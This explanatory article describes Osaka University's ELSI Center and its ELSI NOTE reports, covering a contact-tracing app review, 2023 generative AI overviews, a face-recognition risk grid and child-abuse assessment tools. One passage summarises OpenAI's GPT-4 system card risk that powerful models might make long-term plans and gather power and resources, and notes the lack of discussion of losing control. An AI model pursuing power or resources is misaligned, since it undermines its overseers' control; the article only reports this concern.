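# ELSI NOTE: Osaka University's reports on the ethics of AI and other new technologies

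## What ELSI NOTE is and who publishes it

ELSI NOTE is a numbered series of free reports on the ethical, legal and social issues that new technologies raise. Osaka University's Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues ("the Center", known in Japan as the ELSI Center) has published the series since April 2020, mostly in Japanese. A report, or "note", may review the literature on quantum technology, record a round-table discussion or examine the risks of a face-recognition gate. The series had reached No. 67 by the end of February 2026, and recent notes deal with artificial intelligence much more often than the early ones did.

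### Where ELSI comes from

ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues, or "implications" in the original American usage. The term goes back to a press conference on 1 October 1988, where the molecular biologist James Watson took charge of the Human Genome Project, the American-led effort to map and sequence human DNA. Watson said there that 3% of the project's research money should go to studying its ethical, legal and social implications, according to webAkashi's *ELSI and Digital Constitutionalism* (2026), an article in a Japanese publisher's web magazine. Few people had expected this, but the worry behind it was old. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* notes that eugenics had given American states their rationale for mass sterilization, and that genetic information could expose people who carry genetic disorders to stigma and discrimination.

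The ELSI programme formally began in 1990 and received between 3% and 5% of the genome institute's research budget. *Adapt or perish*, a study of European research funding, points out that this made the US National Institutes of Health the largest public funder of bioethics research in the world. The arrangement was odd because a scientific project was paying for research that might slow it down.

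Europe took up the idea in 1994 as ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "implications". Since about 2011 European funders have put more weight on responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach that brings social values into research from the start.

The term caught on more slowly in Japan. Atsuo Kishimoto, the Center's director, writes in *Overview of the ELSI Center and Its History So Far* that Japanese researchers used it mainly in the life sciences, either as a synonym for bioethics or as a label for everything that was not technology, and that for a long time there was almost no money for ELSI research. The government did adopt the phrase in its third Science and Technology Basic Plan, for 2006 to 2010, which had a section on dealing responsibly with ethical, legal and social issues. According to webAkashi, this emphasis lasted through the fifth plan and has been weaker since.

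Kishimoto's distinction between the ethical, legal and social parts of ELSI helps explain what the Center does. By ethics he means the norms people ought to rely on, which are fairly stable and form the basis of law. "Social" refers to how the public reacts, which changes quickly. A company can therefore obey the law and still run into trouble, or build something so new that no law covers it yet. Because law lags behind technology and public opinion shifts, Kishimoto thinks developers should rely on ethics. Ethics may be less stable than he suggests, since views on privacy have changed a good deal, and he himself presents the division as a rough one.

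### The Center and its money

Osaka University founded the Center on 1 April 2020, according to the Center's news list. Its background goes back to September 2019, when the university's Institute for Datability Science began joint research with the advertising company Dentsu. Several other Japanese universities have since opened their own ELSI centres, and webAkashi describes an "ELSI boom" that began with Osaka's.

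The Center's formal Japanese name translates roughly as "research center for the co-creation of social technology". "Social technology" here means anything that closes the gap between an invention and the society meant to use it, such as ethics guidelines, checklists, technical standards or a well-evidenced case for changing a regulation.

The Center's *Annual Report 2024*, which covers April 2024 to March 2025, shows three divisions with 20 staff between them, besides the division heads:

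- The General Research Division (six staff), under Masaki Fukuda, a specialist in information and communications law, studies methods and governance.
- The Practice Research Division (eleven staff), under Kishimoto, runs joint projects with companies and with researchers elsewhere.
- A smaller division (three staff) carries the views of citizens to industry and government.

Dozens of academics from other parts of the university and from outside it hold additional posts. Many of the staff are lawyers, including specialists in robot law, constitutional law and AI. The staff also includes sociologists, philosophers, historians of science, an expert on face-recognition technology and a musicologist. Kishimoto, whose field is risk research, wrote or co-wrote at least 12 of the 29 notes from No. 39 to No. 67.

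Public grants fund part of the Center's work. Projects under the Japan Science and Technology Agency and the government's Moonshot programme began in 2020, and in February 2025 the Center joined AIOLIA, a European Union project on AI ethics with 20 participating organisations. The rest of its outside work comes from companies. Between April 2020 and March 2025 it ran ten projects with nine of them: Dentsu, the online marketplace Mercari, NEC, the research laboratories of the broadcaster NHK, Ricoh, PwC Consulting (twice), Kumonos, Mitsubishi Electric and NTT's social informatics laboratories. The annual report does not list amounts, so it is unclear how much the Center depends on this income.

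Mercari is the Center's closest partner. In July 2025 the two opened a joint laboratory. The university already had 24 such laboratories in other fields, but this was its first in the humanities and social sciences. Several notes come from this collaboration. No. 36 examines the pay gap between men and women at Mercari, as announced in *New ELSI Note Released* by the company's research arm, Mercari R4D. No. 40 describes an application form for ethics review of Mercari's own research, and No. 55 compares how Nintendo sold its Switch 2 console in Japan and the United States. PwC's project on quantum technology produced No. 41, No. 45 and No. 48, and its project on food produced No. 50, a survey of schoolchildren about insect-based animal feed. No. 44, on virtual spaces built from 3D scanning data, comes from the work with Kumonos.

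A note on Mercari's pay gap, written with Mercari, uses data that no outsider could get, but it is not an independent audit. From May 2024, Mitsubishi Electric and the Center studied the risks of particular uses of generative AI. No company project is closer to the subject of the AI notes, yet the annual report lists no note as coming from it.

### How a note comes out

Each note has a cover with its number, date, and authors' names and positions. The notes are the length of a long article. No. 4 has 26 pages, and No. 37, on a Japanese version of a card deck for assessing the impact of technology, has 29, according to the reference in Osaka University (2026). The Center translates the titles into English on its website but seldom translates the text.

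The Center then gives the note a catalogue page and deposits the file in the university's online archive, which assigns a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets others cite it. The page for No. 67, Yamamoto, Kogetsu and colleagues' *Design of a Q-sort method for evaluating people's values* (2026), is typical: a date, four authors, the language (Japanese) and a link to the archive. (In a Q-sort, people rank statements against each other on a fixed grid.)

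There appears to be no statement that outside experts review the notes before publication. The archive's cover sheet for No. 4 labels the file "VoR" (version of record), a librarian's term for the final published form that doesn't imply refereeing. The Center describes the series in its annual report as a way of introducing the latest trends in ELSI research and practice. The notes are best read as working papers, though some of the research behind them goes on to appear in journals. For example, Amelia Katirai and Yusuke Nagato, both of the Center, published a paper from the Mercari collaboration in *AI and Ethics* in 2024.

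### No. 4: ten questions about a contact-tracing app

This light process lets the Center work quickly. Kishimoto calls the Center's research style "agile" in slides (Osaka University ELSI Center, 2025), and the series worked that way from its first month. In spring 2020 the Japanese government was preparing COCOA, the COVID-19 Contact-Confirming Application. Phones with the app would use Bluetooth to log other phones nearby. If a user tested positive and agreed to report it, the app would alert people who had been within one metre of that user for 15 minutes or more.

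On 30 April, when almost no information about the app was available, Kishimoto and Fumiko Kudo (2020) posted ten perspectives to help users decide whether to install it. They labelled it a draft, Ver. 0.8, and gave an e-mail address for comments. Ver. 0.9 followed on 12 May, with changes prompted by readers and an added list of three requests to the developers. Ver. 1.0 came out on 18 June, one day before the app.

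The ten perspectives, in the wording of the English translation slightly shortened, ask the user to:

1. confirm the purpose of the app;
2. make sure that its use is voluntary;
3. know the meaning and accuracy of a "close contact" alert;
4. understand what the app can and cannot do;
5. understand how it uses data;
6. make sure that the data is secure;
7. know who has access to what;
8. check for consideration of people who cannot use the app;
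9. know what to do after an alert;
10. check that third-party experts can review it.

Each heading has more detailed questions under it. For Ver. 1.0, Kishimoto and Kudo looked for answers to each question in the health ministry's official documents, and used the app's specification and an expert panel's evaluation as further evidence. They added blue comments on points that the government had dealt with and red comments on points that it had not.

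The app handled data well. It kept contact records on the user's own phone, changed the identifying codes every ten minutes, and let the records expire after 14 days. Answers on other points were less complete. Kishimoto and Kudo found no justification in any document for the threshold of one metre and 15 minutes. The specification put changing people's behaviour first among the app's aims, whereas the ministry put quicker help from public health centres first, and they suspected that the priorities had switched between the two. They warned that people might take the absence of an alert as proof that they were not infected. They also found nothing on alternatives for people without a smartphone, when only 18.8% of Japanese in their seventies had one. The expert panel had met twice and had no power to enforce its advice, and the ministry had not replied to it publicly.

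Blue slightly outweighed red. The technology itself did well, and most of the gaps concerned the app's circumstances and what would happen after its release. Kishimoto and Kudo suggested that readers who found ten perspectives exhausting rely on an organisation or expert they trusted. For that reason, the two asked the developers to secure at least the tenth perspective.

This work was useful because it appeared just before the national launch, when a journal could hardly have published it in time, but the haste also limited it. Kishimoto and Kudo checked documents against a list of questions and did not test the app, so they could find a missing explanation but not a fault in the code. A red mark may only mean that the ministry had not written something down. They said that their verdicts were based on what was public on 17 June and that they expected the balance of colours to change. The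 English translation, dated October 2020, includes the questions and a two-sentence summary of the overall result in its introduction, but the point-by-point findings are only in Japanese.

### Output and subjects

The Center published eight notes in its first fiscal year (April 2020 to March 2021), eight in the second and nine in the third. Judging by the numbering, it published 13 in fiscal 2023. It published 16 in fiscal 2024, No. 39 to No. 54, and another 13 by 28 February 2026, the date of No. 67. That was the newest entry in the Center's news list in March 2026. The Center has been publishing more than one note a month, so it has very likely released more since.

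A count by title shows how the subjects have shifted. It leaves out the 13 notes of fiscal 2023.

| Subject | No. 1–25 (April 2020 to March 2023) | No. 39–67 (April 2024 to February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by name | 0 | 5 |
| Data, biometrics and digital services | 4 | 9 |
| Life sciences, neuroscience, molecular robots | 10 | 1 |
| Quantum technology | 2 | 2 |
| Military or other hostile use of research | 3 | 0 |
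| Research policy, research ethics, ELSI and RRI as concepts | 3 | 6 |
| Business, everyday life and other | 3 | 6 |

Some of these assignments are debatable, but the overall shift is fairly clear. The early notes stayed close to the biology that ELSI came from, and the later ones follow the Center's digital projects and its company partners. The five recent notes with AI in their titles cover schools, the assessment of suspected child abuse, university admissions, personal data and healthcare.

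The table slightly undercounts the notes on AI, because some concern AI systems without using the term in the title. One example is No. 43, a risk assessment of face recognition at Osaka University's own entrances. It lists what could go wrong with the system, rates each item by likelihood and severity, and gives a response. The Center then rates every risk again with the countermeasures in place to find the residual risk, which is the risk that remains.

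ELSI NOTE first covered generative AI in 2023, in two reviews, No. 26 and No. 30. Generative AI produces text, images or other content after training on large collections of human work.

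## Two reviews of generative AI from 2023, and who used them

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. On 12 April 2023 the Center published No. 26, Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto's *An overview of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues of Generative AI* (2023). The 37-page note reviews what researchers, journalists, companies and regulators had said about AI that makes images and text. Its title ends with "March 2023 Edition", and in the introduction Katirai and colleagues warn that things would probably look quite different in a week, a month, six months or a year. They were right, and the note is now mainly useful as a record of what worried people that spring.

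### Three old questions and what they miss

Katirai and colleagues start from three long-standing questions about AI: whether developers gathered and processed the training data properly, whether the algorithm is accurate and fair, and whether the outputs and uses are proper. They think these questions are not enough for generative AI. A generator trained on past work can repeat old errors and stereotypes. It also leaves out anything that nobody has digitised, such as a style of painting with no scans online, and few users will notice the gap. Because the same model can serve almost any purpose, they also want to look at its effects on whole sectors of society.

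The note has one part on image generators and one on text generators, and both use the same seven headings. These examples give an idea of the range:

| Heading | Image generators | Text generators |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pornography in Stable Diffusion's training data | Kenyan workers on less than $2 an hour who labelled abusive text for OpenAI |
| Copyright | A lawsuit by artists against three companies | The US ruling on Google Books as a possible precedent |
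| Bias | Western art as the default style | Muslims linked with violence |
| Privacy and security | Models that reproduce their training images | A ChatGPT fault that showed users other people's chat titles and payment details |
| Information environment | Fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest | Google's and Microsoft's chatbots citing each other |
| Natural environment | About 15 tonnes of CO2 equivalent to develop the first Stable Diffusion | 552 tonnes of CO2 to train GPT-3 |
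| Risks from advanced systems | Whether people will still be able to tell AI art from human art | OpenAI's refusal to publish details of GPT-4 |

A third part covers reactions in education, marketing, academic publishing, journalism, entertainment, law and medicine. The technology site CNET, for example, let AI write financial explainers under the byline "CNET Money Staff" and later found mistakes in more than half of them. A judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT legal questions and included the exchange in a court document. The journal *Nature* ruled that a language model cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The note closes with early responses from governments and campaigners.

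### Copyright

Most of the copyright discussion concerns Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022. It was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images that a German non-profit had gathered from the web. Stability AI did not remove copyrighted works, so users could ask for pictures in the style of living artists. Katirai and colleagues report a complaint about "data laundering": a non-profit can collect protected works fairly easily for research, and a company that funds it can then build a commercial product on the collection without paying anyone.

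Katirai and colleagues also give the counterargument that human artists borrow too, although artists sometimes credit their sources, which the image generators of 2023 could not do. They cite two American legal scholars, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argued in 2021 that developers should be free to train on any work, since wider access to data makes algorithms better, safer and fairer. One direction they suggest is finding ways to credit or pay artists.

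Japan had already dealt with part of this question in 2018, when it added Article 30-4 to its Copyright Act. The article allows people to use a work without permission when they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. One listed case is data analysis, which the law defines as extracting information about language, sounds, images or other elements from many works or a large body of other information, and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing it. Machine learning fits that description, and Katirai and colleagues say the drafters had it in mind.

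Their summary leaves out that Article 30-4 does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, so a reader who relied on No. 26 alone would think Japanese law more permissive than it is. Much of the Japanese debate has been about when a use causes such harm. *Tentative Summary of Issues on AI* (26 May 2023), by the Japanese government's expert panel, the AI Strategy Council, lists this among the questions that specialists still had to work out.

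On the outputs of a generator, Katirai and colleagues separate three problems:

- **Whether an AI output has copyright at all.** It needs a human creative contribution. A prompt might supply one, but outsiders may have no way to check what the prompt was.
- **An output that resembles an image in the training data.** Between humans, access to the earlier work counts towards showing that someone relied on it, and a court might extend that reasoning to a model.
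- **An output that resembles some other existing image.** They ask whether the output might escape infringement because it is not a "work" in the legal sense. This looks weak, since a photocopy is not an original work either and can still infringe.

The part on lawsuits contains an error. Katirai and colleagues write that the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in the United States and Britain. Getty's American complaint, filed in Delaware in February 2023, names only Stability AI, and so does its British claim. Artists had sued all three companies in a class action in California on 13 January. Katirai and colleagues describe that case correctly in the previous paragraph, so they probably confused the two.

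Courts and officials have since answered some of these questions. In March 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs issued guidance that Article 30-4 does not cover training meant to reproduce the creative expression of the works used. In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected most of Getty's case, after Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself. Two federal judges in California found in June 2025 that training on books was fair use (the American exception for certain unlicensed uses), but their reasoning differed, and one of them did not extend the finding to a stored library of pirated copies. As of late 2026, countries still differ on when training needs permission.

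In March 2023 the European Union's AI Act was still a bill, and it was unclear whether systems like ChatGPT would count as high-risk. The Act now has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and sets no fines.

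### Bias

For images, Katirai and colleagues begin with art history. Western art dominates the internet and therefore the training data, so users who don't name a style will usually get a Western one. Adding art from elsewhere helps little because so much less of it is online. They ask what a fair dataset would look like but don't answer the question. They also point out that art outside the dataset is at least safe from imitation.

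They then cite research. One study warned that generators may reduce artists to stereotypes of their style, or show historical events in ways that people of the time would not have recognised. Another found that a model had picked up racial and gender biases from ImageNet, a widely used set of web images, without using labels for the pictures. A third tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion and found that they linked men closely to "intellectual" and "stubborn", but much less to "compassionate" and "emotional".

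For text, one group of researchers gave language models unfinished sentences about LGBTQIA+ people. The models filled the gap with a harmful word 7% of the time, and 13% of the generated sentences were harmful. One model completed "The transgender is a" with "disability". Other work explains that such results can arise because a language model favours strings that were frequent in its training data. When asked to name a country, for example, it tends to answer "America". A large training set does not prevent this. English made up 93% of the text used to train GPT-3, and people with little internet access contributed hardly any of it.

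Katirai and colleagues also describe the American argument over "woke AI", in which right-wing commentators accused ChatGPT of a left-wing slant and Elon Musk expressed concern. They note that people disagree about what counts as bias, but they do not choose a definition, so they give political complaints the same weight as measured error rates. A larger gap is that no study under this heading tested Japanese-language output, although the note is for Japanese readers. Given their point about the 93%, results in Japanese could be quite different.

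The Center also began joint research on bias in image generators with the university's Institute for Datability Science, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). A paper from this work, *Situating the social issues of image generation models in the model life cycle*, appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in July 2024, according to the following year's report.

### A review made from news and preprints

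Only about ten of the 137 footnotes in No. 26 cite Japanese-language sources. Eight cite the American technology site The Verge, and more than a dozen cite preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. In the spring of 2023 there was little else to use, because peer-reviewed work on ChatGPT barely existed. The report gave Japanese readers a summary of a debate that was going on mostly in English, but Katirai and colleagues rarely weigh one source against another. They repeat OpenAI's own figures on GPT-4, such as an 82% drop in its tendency to answer forbidden requests compared with GPT-3.5, and attribute them clearly, but offer no independent check.

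No. 26 shows signs of haste besides the Getty error. It dates a poll of Stanford students about their use of ChatGPT to January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out. The web address in the footnote shows that the student newspaper ran the story in January 2023. A footnote to a claim about the environmental impact of language models leads to a *Guardian* article on e-mail scams. These errors don't undermine the overall picture, but anyone who wants to cite a detail from No. 26 should check the source in the footnote first.

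The part on advanced AI is the thinnest. Under that heading, the image section covers whether AI art democratises art or steals from artists, and mentions a Japanese manifesto on art that AI might make for itself. The text section covers whether a private company should control such an influential technology, and mentions a US senator's mistaken belief that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry. Neither section deals with the possibility that people might lose control of a very capable system.

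That possibility comes up elsewhere, in a summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran. One of the twelve risks it lists is that powerful models might begin to make long-term plans and act on them, or to gather power and resources. Katirai and colleagues translate this into Japanese without discussing it further. They return to the subject only at the end, where they mention the open letter of 29 March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They were writing about what people were discussing at the time, and much of that was copyright and homework. Still, their review contains little about the risks that occupy AI developers and governments in late 2026.

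The warning about outdated information soon proved accurate. No. 26 reports that Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March to stop processing Italians' data, and that ChatGPT was no longer available in Italy. Italy had lifted the order by the time the AI Strategy Council issued its paper on 26 May.

### No. 30 and the turn to policy

The second review, No. 30, came out on 5 September 2023. Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide's *Overview of Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Generative AI* (2023) covers April to August of that year. It has the same three authors as No. 26, with Kishimoto now listed first, and at 67 pages it is nearly twice as long. Its focus, according to the subtitle, is global policy trends.

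The events of those months probably explain the change, since by the summer there was a good deal of policy to compare and not just the isolated reactions reported in March. In April China asked for comments on draft rules that would require generated content to reflect socialist values and have the authorities review services before launch. In May a committee of the European Parliament voted to make the AI bill stricter, and US Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies and urged them to protect the public. The AI Strategy Council's survey of other countries covers all of these events.

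Japan chaired the G7 group of wealthy democracies in 2023. At their summit in Hiroshima in May, the leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process, in which ministers were to discuss generative AI and report by the end of the year. *International Rule-Making on AI and the Impact of Generative AI* (2023), by the Japanese digital policy foundation JIPDEC, recounts Japan's earlier efforts. Japan had proposed guidelines for AI research to G7 ministers in 2016 and taken its principles for "human-centred" AI to the G20 in 2019. Both texts were voluntary, and the AI Strategy Council kept to that approach in May 2023. It wanted developers to follow existing laws and guidelines first, and the government to consider new measures only where those fell short. It also counted a failure to use AI as a risk, since Japan's productivity might fall behind that of other countries.

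No third review appears among the notes up to No. 67, although both titles name the period covered, which suggests that more were to come. The Center has instead covered single fields, as in No. 62, Li, Matsumoto and colleagues' *AI Use Cases in University Admissions in Japan and Abroad and Their ELSI* (2025), which Katirai co-authored. A general overview would have been much harder to write by then. The Center may also have had less need of one, because so many other organisations were summarising AI policy.

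### Who read them

According to their catalogue records, No. 26 had 13,607 accesses in the university's online archive by 7 February 2026, and No. 30 had 2,811 by 19 February. That is about 400 a month since publication for No. 26 and about 95 for No. 30. No. 57, Wakabayashi and Kishimoto's 2025 casebook on generative AI in education, had 347 accesses after three months, or a little under 120 a month, though notes presumably get most of their attention early on.

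These are rough figures for accesses, not readers, and some accesses may come from automated programs. On the other hand, the archive does not count downloads of No. 26 from the Center's own website.

Publicity probably explains part of the gap between the two reviews. The Center issued a press release about No. 26 on 18 April 2023, and five days later the *Asahi Shimbun*, one of Japan's largest newspapers, ran an article on the Center's work. The Center's 2023 report lists only one other press release that year, about quantum technology. No. 26 also came out when many Japanese institutions were deciding what to do about ChatGPT and had little material in Japanese to guide them.

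Osaka University was one of them. In April 2023 it issued guidance on generative AI for students and staff, which the Center helped to write. In September Kishimoto lectured to the university's teaching staff on generative AI and global policy. At the same event, Urata (2023), in *On the Use of Generative AI in Classes*, presented the university's guidance in five points, the last of which was that the Center was studying the ethical, legal and social issues. Urata had asked ChatGPT to write the summary.

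The clearest use outside the university is in a webinar by the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a think tank. Its researcher Hara based the slides, *Generative AI Use as Part of Digital Transformation, and ELSI*, on two texts, No. 26 and a newspaper column on learning English. Hara reproduced the three standard questions and the list of headings, and marked several of the image issues as ones where the law urgently needed updating. Hara also argued, as the note does not, that people need a grounding in philosophy, literature and aesthetics, because otherwise they cannot tell what a machine's output may be drawing on. The slides cite a web page from 2024, so Hara was still using No. 26 to outline the subject well after its contents had aged, and its headings seem to have lasted better than its examples.

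Academic citation is harder to assess. *Survey on the Educational Use of Generative AI at Osaka University*, an August 2024 conference paper by Murakami, Urata and Nagaoka, cites No. 30 as its first reference. The citation supports one sentence in the introduction, which says that generative AI has raised ethical, legal and social issues. The design of their survey, which covered 206 students and 245 teachers, does not depend on the note. All three also work at Osaka University, so the citation is weak evidence that No. 30 was used elsewhere.

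The AI Strategy Council did not cite either review, or any other ELSI NOTE, in the government document where No. 26 would have been most useful. The council wrote this paper six weeks after No. 26 appeared, on much the same subject. The missing citations are only weak evidence that the council didn't use the reviews, because the paper has just four footnotes, all on definitions or official policy. None of the council's eight members came from Osaka University. They discussed seven risks, including leaks of confidential data, crime, disinformation, copyright and unemployment. They gave one sentence to bias, which fills several pages of No. 26, saying that other countries were paying attention to it and that it needed watching.

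## Assessments of particular AI systems, and what they changed

The 2023 reviews summarised existing writing on generative AI. Several later notes look at systems already built or in use. The most thorough is No. 43, Kishimoto, Tanaka and colleagues' *Risk assessment of OUID (Osaka University IDentity) system* (2024), on the university's face-recognition entrances.

### Face recognition at the university's doors

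The university's buildings had used keys, chip cards and magnetic cards. People lost their cards, magnetic strips failed, and offices kept handwritten registers of borrowed keys. To reduce this work, the university's digital transformation office installed cameras at 27 places and linked them to a cloud service from the electronics company NEC. As of May 2024, this was the largest installation of its kind at a Japanese university.

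Users upload a photograph, which goes to both the university's server and NEC's cloud. The camera at the door photographs the user's face, the software compares its features with those in the uploaded photograph, and the door unlocks if the match is close enough. The system deletes the pictures taken at the door after about two weeks. Use is voluntary, and the old cards still work.

The Center first heard of the plan from a press release in December 2023, according to Kishimoto's 2025 slides. This is a little surprising, because it had been doing joint research on face recognition with NEC since July 2022. According to the slides, the Center then contacted the digital office, whereas No. 43 states that the office requested the assessment. Both could be true if the Center made contact first and the office then made a formal request. About ten people carried out the assessment between January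 and March 2024, and the note came out on 5 June, as the trial began.

No rule required an ethics committee to review the system. Those committees review research, and the slides stress that they do not cover teaching or administration. An experiment on a few volunteers' faces could therefore need approval even though a camera system for the whole university does not.

### The risk grid

The method is a form of privacy impact assessment. Such an assessment is done before a system is used, and examines how the system could harm people through their personal data. Western governments introduced these assessments for public agencies, and since 2018 EU law has also required companies to do them for high-risk uses of data. Japan's privacy regulator only encourages them. There is no standard way to do one. American and Australian agencies check a project against a list of principles, while Britain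 and New Zealand use grids of different sizes.

The Center and NEC developed a four-by-four grid, drawing on an international standard for these assessments. Assessors score each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and from 1 to 4 for likelihood, then multiply the two scores.

| Severity | Very low likelihood (1) | Some likelihood (2) | Fairly high likelihood (3) | Very high likelihood (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
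| Extreme (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Serious (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Limited (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Negligible (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The organisation must act on a score of 8 or more, should act if it can on a score from 3 to 6, and may leave a score of 1 or 2 alone. Kishimoto and colleagues call these responses "avoid", "reduce" and "retain". "Avoid" is a confusing label because in risk management it usually means giving up the activity, while here it only means that countermeasures are compulsory.

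The assessors also agreed on what the numbers meant. For mental distress, severity ran from slight discomfort (1) through temporary harm (2) and harm that needs treatment (3) to harm a person cannot recover from (4). Likelihood depended on whether the share of people affected was under 1%, at least 1%, at least 10%, or at least half.

These definitions make it easier for a group to agree, but the multiplication gives odd results. Permanent psychological harm to just under 1% of users would score 4, the same as temporary harm to 5% of them. Among 10,000 users, nearly a hundred could be permanently harmed without the grid requiring the university to act.

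### One risk from start to finish

Kishimoto and colleagues first decided that the system needed a full assessment, because it was new to the university, used sensitive data and would stand where many outsiders pass. They then listed the people who pass there, including students, staff, children at the campus nursery, canteen workers, contractors, hospital patients and people living nearby.

Each assessor wrote down possible risks, who would suffer and what that person would want to protect. This produced 57 entries, which the group merged into 13. The largest, with 21 entries, was poor explanation, which covered fears of being monitored and the mistaken belief that cards no longer worked. Recognition errors came next, with eight.

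Risk 13, "invalid consent", came from a single entry about an employee who might register unwillingly because the department is promoting the system and everyone else has joined. The framework's category for this kind of harm is freedom and autonomy, which it measures by how far people hold back or change their decisions and how many people do so.

The group scored the worst case it could reasonably imagine. It rated invalid consent as one of the high risks. Four of the 13 risks required action, eight fell in the middle band and one could be left alone.

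After asking the digital office what it had already done, the group drew up twelve countermeasures. Two dealt with invalid consent: information sessions before the launch, with a video for those who missed them, and a ban on using registration or usage rates as performance targets for departments. The group then scored every risk again as if all twelve were in place. The score for invalid consent fell sharply, to 6 at most, since no risk stayed at 8 or above. Kishimoto and colleagues credit the information sessions with much of the drop. The ban on targets looks more important, because the sessions do little to restrain a manager who wants everyone to register.

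The improvement for recognition errors is less convincing. The group scored the risks on the assumption that people could keep using their cards, then counted continued card use among the measures that reduced this risk. The initial score may therefore have already included part of the benefit.

Timing also limited the assessment, which began after the university had announced the system. The first question on the Center and NEC's own checklist for face recognition is whether the technology is necessary at all, but none of the twelve countermeasures was to do without it.

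### What the university did next

The trial went ahead in June 2024, and the Center presented its assessment at an online briefing for the university, according to the Center's annual report. Since then, members of the Center have met the digital office every two weeks to hear about its projects and discuss the ethical and social issues they raise. These meetings are the clearest change from No. 43, because the Center can now learn about such systems directly from the office instead of from a press release.

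It is harder to tell whether the assessment changed the entrances themselves, because Kishimoto and colleagues don't report which of the twelve measures the office adopted. They left cybersecurity out of the assessment because others were handling it, and they also left out possible later uses such as library loans and class attendance. Each new use is supposed to be checked separately to see whether it needs an assessment.

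### AI for assessing child abuse

No. 60, Kishimoto and Kudo's *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (2025), deals with two systems that the Center had no part in. Both were meant to help child guidance centres, the public offices that decide whether to take a child into temporary custody.

Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about 1 billion yen on a national tool for assessing suspected child abuse. Staff would fill in 91 items, such as whether the child had injuries and how the parents behaved. Software trained on about 5,000 past records would then score the need for custody and the risk of further abuse from 0 to 100. In a trial, senior staff from centres in ten local authorities reviewed its scores for 100 old cases. They thought that 41 were too low and 13 too high, and that in eight cases the range was too wide to be useful. Staff could record that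 a child was injured but not how badly, and no item covered weight loss.

The agency published these results in December 2024 and postponed the tool's release. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported them in March 2025, with a headline about errors in 60% of cases. Sakamaki (2025) called the affair a "fiasco" in the title of a comment for MLex, a regulatory news service. The 60% is the rate at which the tool's assessments differed from those of experienced staff in a trial on old cases, which ended before the tool could affect a child. Kishimoto and Kudo point out that design work began in 2021, before ChatGPT, when software was much worse at reading ordinary text. The agency now wants a tool that works from written descriptions.

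The system in Mie Prefecture was a tablet app that grew out of research on about 6,000 local cases, and all the prefecture's child guidance centres had been using it since July 2020. In February 2022 a nursery reported bruises on a small girl. Staff decided not to take her into custody, partly because the bruises were slight and the mother seemed willing to accept guidance. The next day the app gave a "protection rate" of 39%, meaning that staff had taken the child into custody in 39% of similar past cases. The girl died in May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother. Much of the press coverage gave the impression that officials had left her at home because of the AI.

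The order of events rules that out for the original decision. Mie Prefecture's review committee (2024), as quoted in No. 60, found no sign in the login records that the caseworker or managers had looked at the AI's result that day. It concluded that staff had hardly used the AI and recommended using it more. Kotani, Yonemura and colleagues (2021) had warned of nearly the opposite problem, growing dependence on AI, when they examined the ethics of such systems.

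But the login records only cover the day of the decision. The 39% then stayed on file for more than a year without an update, because staff couldn't get to see the family, and the head of the centre later said that the figure had felt about right. It is still unclear whether it reassured anyone during that year. The number also reflects past custody decisions, though it is easy to misread as the chance that a child is in danger. Kishimoto and Kudo note that centres often cannot take in a child for lack of space. Mie had 35 places. The scores of a tool trained on such decisions may therefore reflect the shortage of places as well as the danger to the child.

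Kishimoto and Kudo conclude that the AI became a scapegoat in Mie, and that this drew attention away from human decisions. They also ask whether the government started in the wrong place. In a 2020 survey, more than 90% of the child guidance centres that replied did not analyse their own case data at all.

No. 60 mainly proposes an "ELSI of withdrawal", in which agencies decide in advance what result would make them stop a project, and publish the lessons if they do stop. According to the report, Japanese officials find this hard because stopping means admitting a mistake and can damage careers. The proposal is sensible, though the national agency did more or less what it recommends when it tested its tool and held it back. No. 60 also quotes social media posts and expert criticism without giving sources, on the grounds that many of the originals have been deleted, so readers can't check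 that part.

Kudo returned to child protection in No. 70, *Issues in AI consultations, reports to the police and crime coverage* (2026). The paper discusses a case in which someone confided in a chatbot. Within a short time, a child guidance centre had gone to the police, the media had covered the story and the person was facing abuse online. Kudo argues that chatbots can help victims of domestic violence or child abuse find support, but that the rules need revising to keep them safe.

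### Case collections on schools, admissions and personal data

No. 57 collects incidents and guidelines on generative AI in education up to July 2025. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto drew on material gathered by their research project in Japan and abroad, and do not describe a search procedure. Their main finding is that schools and universities want to catch students who cheat with AI but can't do so reliably, and the mistakes harm students. One final-year student at the University of California had to prove her innocence after the detection tool Turnitin wrongly flagged her essay. The file's editing history cleared her, but she still had to tell law schools about the investigation. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto also cite Liang and colleagues, who found that detectors flagged 61% of texts by non-native writers of English and 5% of those by native speakers. The study dates from 2023, so the exact rates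 are weak evidence about current tools.

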